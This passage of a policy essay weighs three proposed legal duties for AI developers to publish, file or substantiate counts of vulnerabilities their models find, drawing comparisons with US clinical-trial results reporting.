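| Exemptions | Steps for unpatched flaws, working exploits, and names of small projects that have no fix yet | Partners' private code | Opinions, and raw totals clearly labelled as unchecked |
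| Checker | The maintainer or an independent firm, for each row | An auditor whom the regulator appoints, using a random sample | An auditor, for any claim of more than 1,000 flaws |
| Penalty | $10,000 a day for each missing row, after a warning | Up to 1% of annual revenue for a false or missing filing | A correction as prominent as the claim, and up to 1% of revenue for a repeat |

The thresholds in the publication and filing rules would exempt hobbyists and most small firms. Only the filing rule would apply to a developer that finds thousands of flaws and tells nobody.

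### The case for a duty

Outsiders can't easily judge what a developer is selling. A company with access to the model can test it on its own code, and more companies have qualified for access since October, but such a test doesn't show whether the developer's published total of vulnerabilities is right. It also doesn't help the maintainers, investors and officials who act on that total without using the model.

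Anthropic itself expects better evidence from others. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks people who report flaws in its systems for the steps to reproduce them. Its rules on HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports, require a working proof of concept and allow the company to close theoretical reports written by AI.

Some of Anthropic's own reports would fail that test. *ANT-2026-3CJT2BP4 · libjxl* (2026) describes a high-severity memory error in an image library, which the security firm Trail of Bits judged a true positive. Claude found the error by analysing the code without running it. The report contains no input that triggers the flaw, and the sealed document gives neither its location nor any reproduction steps. The maintainers released a patch on 30 June, so the report was evidently useful to them, but it gives a sceptic almost nothing to test.

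Government decisions also depend on what these models can do. In June 2026 the American government used export controls to withdraw Anthropic's Mythos 5 three days after its release to vetted defenders, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government eventually lifted the ban and also asked OpenAI to limit the release of a model. It is unclear how much officials relied on the companies' own figures. Trump's order should reduce that reliance by setting up government tests of cyber ability, but those tests are classified, so the public will still depend on what developers publish.

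Finally, a company that makes a promise can also decide what the promise means. Anthropic says in its disclosure policy that a human researcher has "generally" reviewed and confirmed each finding it reports. Yet 63% of the reports on its November dashboard had not gone through the outside firms. Anthropic's own staff may have looked at some of these, but the policy would be hard to break even if they hadn't, because "generally" allows exceptions. The policy also lets Anthropic adjust deadlines in "extenuating circumstances". Many of these exceptions are sensible, but under a legal duty somebody other than Anthropic would decide whether they applied.

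### What happened with clinical trials

American drug companies once had similar freedom over clinical trials. They could publish favorable trials and withhold disappointing ones, which gave doctors a distorted view of the drugs.

A 2007 US law requires sponsors of most clinical trials after the first phase to post their results on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov. The results are due within a year of the trial's primary completion date, according to National Law Review's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026). Sponsors must post them whether they are good or bad, and whether or not the product reaches the market. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026) says the results must include tables of who took part, how the treatment performed and what harms occurred. Enforcement was slow. The detailed regulation came in 2016, and the Bennett Institute's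 online tracker, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, dates the law's practical effect to trials with results due after January 2018.

Many sponsors still don't comply. In April 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the website. The agency had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. According to RTTNews' *FDA Reminds 2200 Sponsors And Researchers To Disclose Trial Results* (2026), some of these companies and researchers may have submitted results that had not yet passed a quality review.

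The law allows large penalties. Thirty days after a first warning, the FDA can publish a notice of noncompliance, which gives the sponsor another 30 days to comply, according to Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020). The agency can then seek up to $10,000, plus $10,000 for each further day, so a sponsor that still didn't comply for a year could owe about $3.7 million. FDA slides also list injunctions, criminal prosecution and cuts to grant funding.

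The FDA has hardly used these powers. UAEM, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, wrote around 2024 that the agency had never fined anyone and had issued only five notices, which UAEM called highly successful. By April 2026 the FDA had issued eight since 2021, according to a Fierce Biotech count cited in *Drugmakers Failing to Make Clinical Trial Results Public, FDA Says* (tdefender), from a newsletter of the anti-vaccine group Children's Health Defense. The latest two went to Duchesnay and Addex in October, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026). That makes about ten notices, compared with more than 3,000 trials on the FDA's list.

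About 70% of covered trials had published results even though the threat of a fine was remote. Some sponsors would have published without the law, so the figure doesn't show how much the law increased publication. But if notices usually work, the FDA could probably have raised compliance just by sending more of them.

Sponsors seem to do better when the FDA asks for particular studies. RAPS's *Study* describes research from July 2026 on studies that the FDA required, or that companies agreed to, when it approved a drug. Companies had completed these studies for nearly nine in ten drugs and had published the vast majority of the results. This measure differs from the one behind the 70% figure, but the result is probably better partly because the FDA knew exactly which studies to expect.

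Publishing the regulator's verdict may help too. The FDA began releasing its letters rejecting new drugs in July 2025. Analysts told BioSpace that companies have since been more open about those decisions (*FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*). One analyst explained that the letter would contradict any company that misrepresented the FDA's reasons.

Several of these lessons apply to AI-found flaws. Developers, like drug companies, gain from publishing successes and leaving out failures. Sponsors have to register a trial around the time it starts, so the Bennett Institute can list overdue results without waiting for the FDA. The equivalent for a developer would be to publish a fingerprint of every candidate flaw when the model produces it, including those the developer never plans to report. The FDA's record also suggests that a duty to report needs a regulator with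 the staff and the will to chase missing reports.

Flaw reports differ from drug trials in other ways. Reproduction steps can help people attack users, a risk that trial results don't create for patients. A trial's sponsor largely controls when it can report, while someone who finds a flaw has to wait for the maintainer's patch. Drug companies also need the FDA's approval to sell their products, which gives the agency far more influence than any regulator has over a developer's flaw reports. Checking would also take much more work, because Anthropic alone has more than ten times as many candidate flaws as there were trials in the FDA's letters.

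### Objections to a duty, and replies

The strongest objection to the publication rule is the danger to users who haven't updated. The exemptions remove much of that danger, because developers list unpatched flaws without reproduction steps and never have to publish working exploits. For simple logic errors, where the steps amount to the attack, the rule would also need a longer wait before publication.

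The filing rule has a different security problem, because it could put thousands of unpatched flaws in one government database. The White House launched its clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, in July without explaining how it would protect sensitive data or which agency would run it day to day, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Trump's order also gives a role to the National Security Agency, which breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones. Companies may fear that the agency would exploit a flaw before the maintainer could fix it. Having the auditor work at the developer's offices would reduce both risks. This objection hardly applies to the claims rule, which involves sharing very little secret information.

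Maintainers could also end up with more work. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings by November, and at most 673 had a CVE or GHSA. If every row needed one, maintainers would face requests for thousands more. Accepting an independent firm's verdict instead, at the developer's expense, would avoid most of this. The filing rule might even save maintainers time. Gold Eagle's software validates reports and removes duplicates before they become cases in the government's disclosure system, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. That would help with programmes like Anthropic's, where about a third of the reports sent without outside review seem to have been duplicates. But Gold Eagle may not be able to cope. Experts quoted by Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, thought the government's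 promises overblown, although they expected some help in deciding which patches matter most.

Trade secrets are a weak objection to publishing reproduction steps, because the steps reveal how to trigger a flaw, not how the model found it. In Anthropic's *ANT-2026-0GNNMNPS · wabt*, the tester only has to write a one-line file and run a conversion program on it with one option switched on, and the program crashes. These steps would not help a rival build a better model.

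The objection is stronger against the filing rule, because logs can reveal prompts, scaffolds and customers' code. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a law firm's guide to Gold Eagle, lists confidentiality and liability among the things companies should consider before taking part. A law could keep the logs confidential, but it would also have to state clearly what the regulator may publish, to avoid disputes like the one over the FDA's release of rejection letters. RAPS's *Expert* reports that the lawyer Eva Temkin thinks releasing the letters while a drug is still unapproved breaks the agency's own regulations and the law on how agencies act.

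In the United States, a duty to publish also has to satisfy the First Amendment. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to make advertisers include factual, uncontroversial information about their services, as long as the requirement isn't too burdensome. Courts have been less lenient about required reports unrelated to advertising. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California probably violated the First Amendment by making social networks report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech.

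A list of software flaws is more factual than a definition of hate speech, so courts might uphold the publication rule, but it is at the greatest risk of the three of being struck down. The filing rule is probably safer because companies already send regulators many confidential technical reports. The claims rule is closest to *Zauderer*, since it applies only when a company has chosen to advertise a number.

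A badly written rule would also encourage developers to maximize their CVE counts. Under Ottenheimer's wording, a developer could improve its record by searching the Linux kernel instead of curl, because CVE identifiers are easy to get for the kernel. This objection weakens the case for a publication rule based on CVEs, but not for one that requires a row for every reported flaw, including those that maintainers rejected. It affects the claims rule only if a developer advertises its CVE count, and it hardly affects the filing rule.

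The last objection is that a mandate might lead companies to disclose less. If publishing its figures exposed Anthropic to legal risk as well as criticism, its lawyers might advise it to take the dashboard down. Jason Oxman, head of the trade group Information Technology Industry Council, argues that the United States leads through "voluntary frameworks rather than regulation", according to CIO Dive.

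The claims rule is the most vulnerable to this, because a company can escape it by making no claims. Little would be lost if those claims lacked good evidence, but losing the dashboard too would be a large loss. The exemption for raw totals labelled as unchecked should protect most of the dashboard. A company could avoid the publication rule only by reporting fewer flaws, which would be worse because the unreported flaws would stay unfixed. The filing rule is harder to avoid by staying silent because it applies to the search itself, though a developer might then search less open-source software.

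### Anthropic's position on 2 November 2026

The publication rule would have required Anthropic to publish far more than it did. By 4 October, the longest ordinary wait of 135 days had passed for all 1,596 flaw reports it had made by 22 May. By Garrity's count, people had validated 467 of these, and Anthropic had sent the other 1,129 to maintainers unvalidated, at the maintainers' request.

The list would have needed full rows for at least 421 patched flaws, including some reported after May. That is nearly twice the 217 that the ledger showed as fixed. Maintainers had patched at most 629 flaws, so at least 967 of the early reports would have appeared without reproduction steps. Many of these would be duplicates, withdrawn findings or false alarms, and the list would reveal how many. Most of the more recent reports would have stayed secret, as would any candidates that Anthropic had not reported.

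Some full rows would still have lacked a working test. Like the libjxl report, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-ZQ8AY22X · craftcms/cms* contains no input that triggers the flaw, though it explains the faulty code in a program for managing websites and points to the fix. The rule could require Anthropic to test such findings before publication, which would take some time, or to mark them as untested.

Under the filing rule, the regulator's auditor would have had access to all 37,966 candidates, including the 367 that outside firms had rejected, along with the logs and any proof-of-concept files. The public would have received an estimate, based on a random sample, of how many of the 31,590 unreviewed candidates were real, and a check on whether Anthropic's totals matched its records, but would not have seen any new project names.

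The claims rule would have changed the dashboard least. Anthropic already defines its 94.2% true positive rate and gives the number of findings behind it. It would have had to add how it chose which candidates to send for review. The rule would have changed the October announcement, that partners had found at least 129,000 "verified" vulnerabilities, much more. Anthropic would have had to state what "verified" meant, how many partners had replied and what supported its estimate that the true impact was at least five times higher. An auditor would then have checked a sample of the partners' records. All the individual flaws could have stayed secret, including those in the partners' private code.

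| Critics' question | Publication rule | Filing rule | Claims rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which flaws make up the 629 patches? | Answered for at least 421 | Answered for the auditor only | Not answered, though an auditor could check the total |
| Can outsiders reproduce the flaws? | Yes, where the steps exist | The auditor can, for a sample | An auditor can, if the claim is large enough |
| What are the CVSS answers behind the severity ratings? | Answered, if each row must include them | Answered for the auditor only | Answered in summary, if Anthropic advertises severity |
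| How many unchecked candidates are real? | Not answered | Answered, with a margin of error | Answered only if Anthropic makes a claim about them |
| Who verified the partners' 129,000 flaws? | Not answered | Not answered, because partners' private code is exempt | Answered |
| Would a cheaper model have found the same flaws? | Not answered directly, though outsiders could try | Not answered | Answered only if Anthropic claims to be better |

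The question about cheaper models matters most to Ottenheimer's readers, who are deciding whether to pay five times the price of Opus. The publication rule would help them a little, because researchers could test other models on the same code, although the researchers would already know where the flaws were. The claims rule would let Anthropic keep selling Mythos without a fair comparison, as long as it stopped claiming that Mythos was better.
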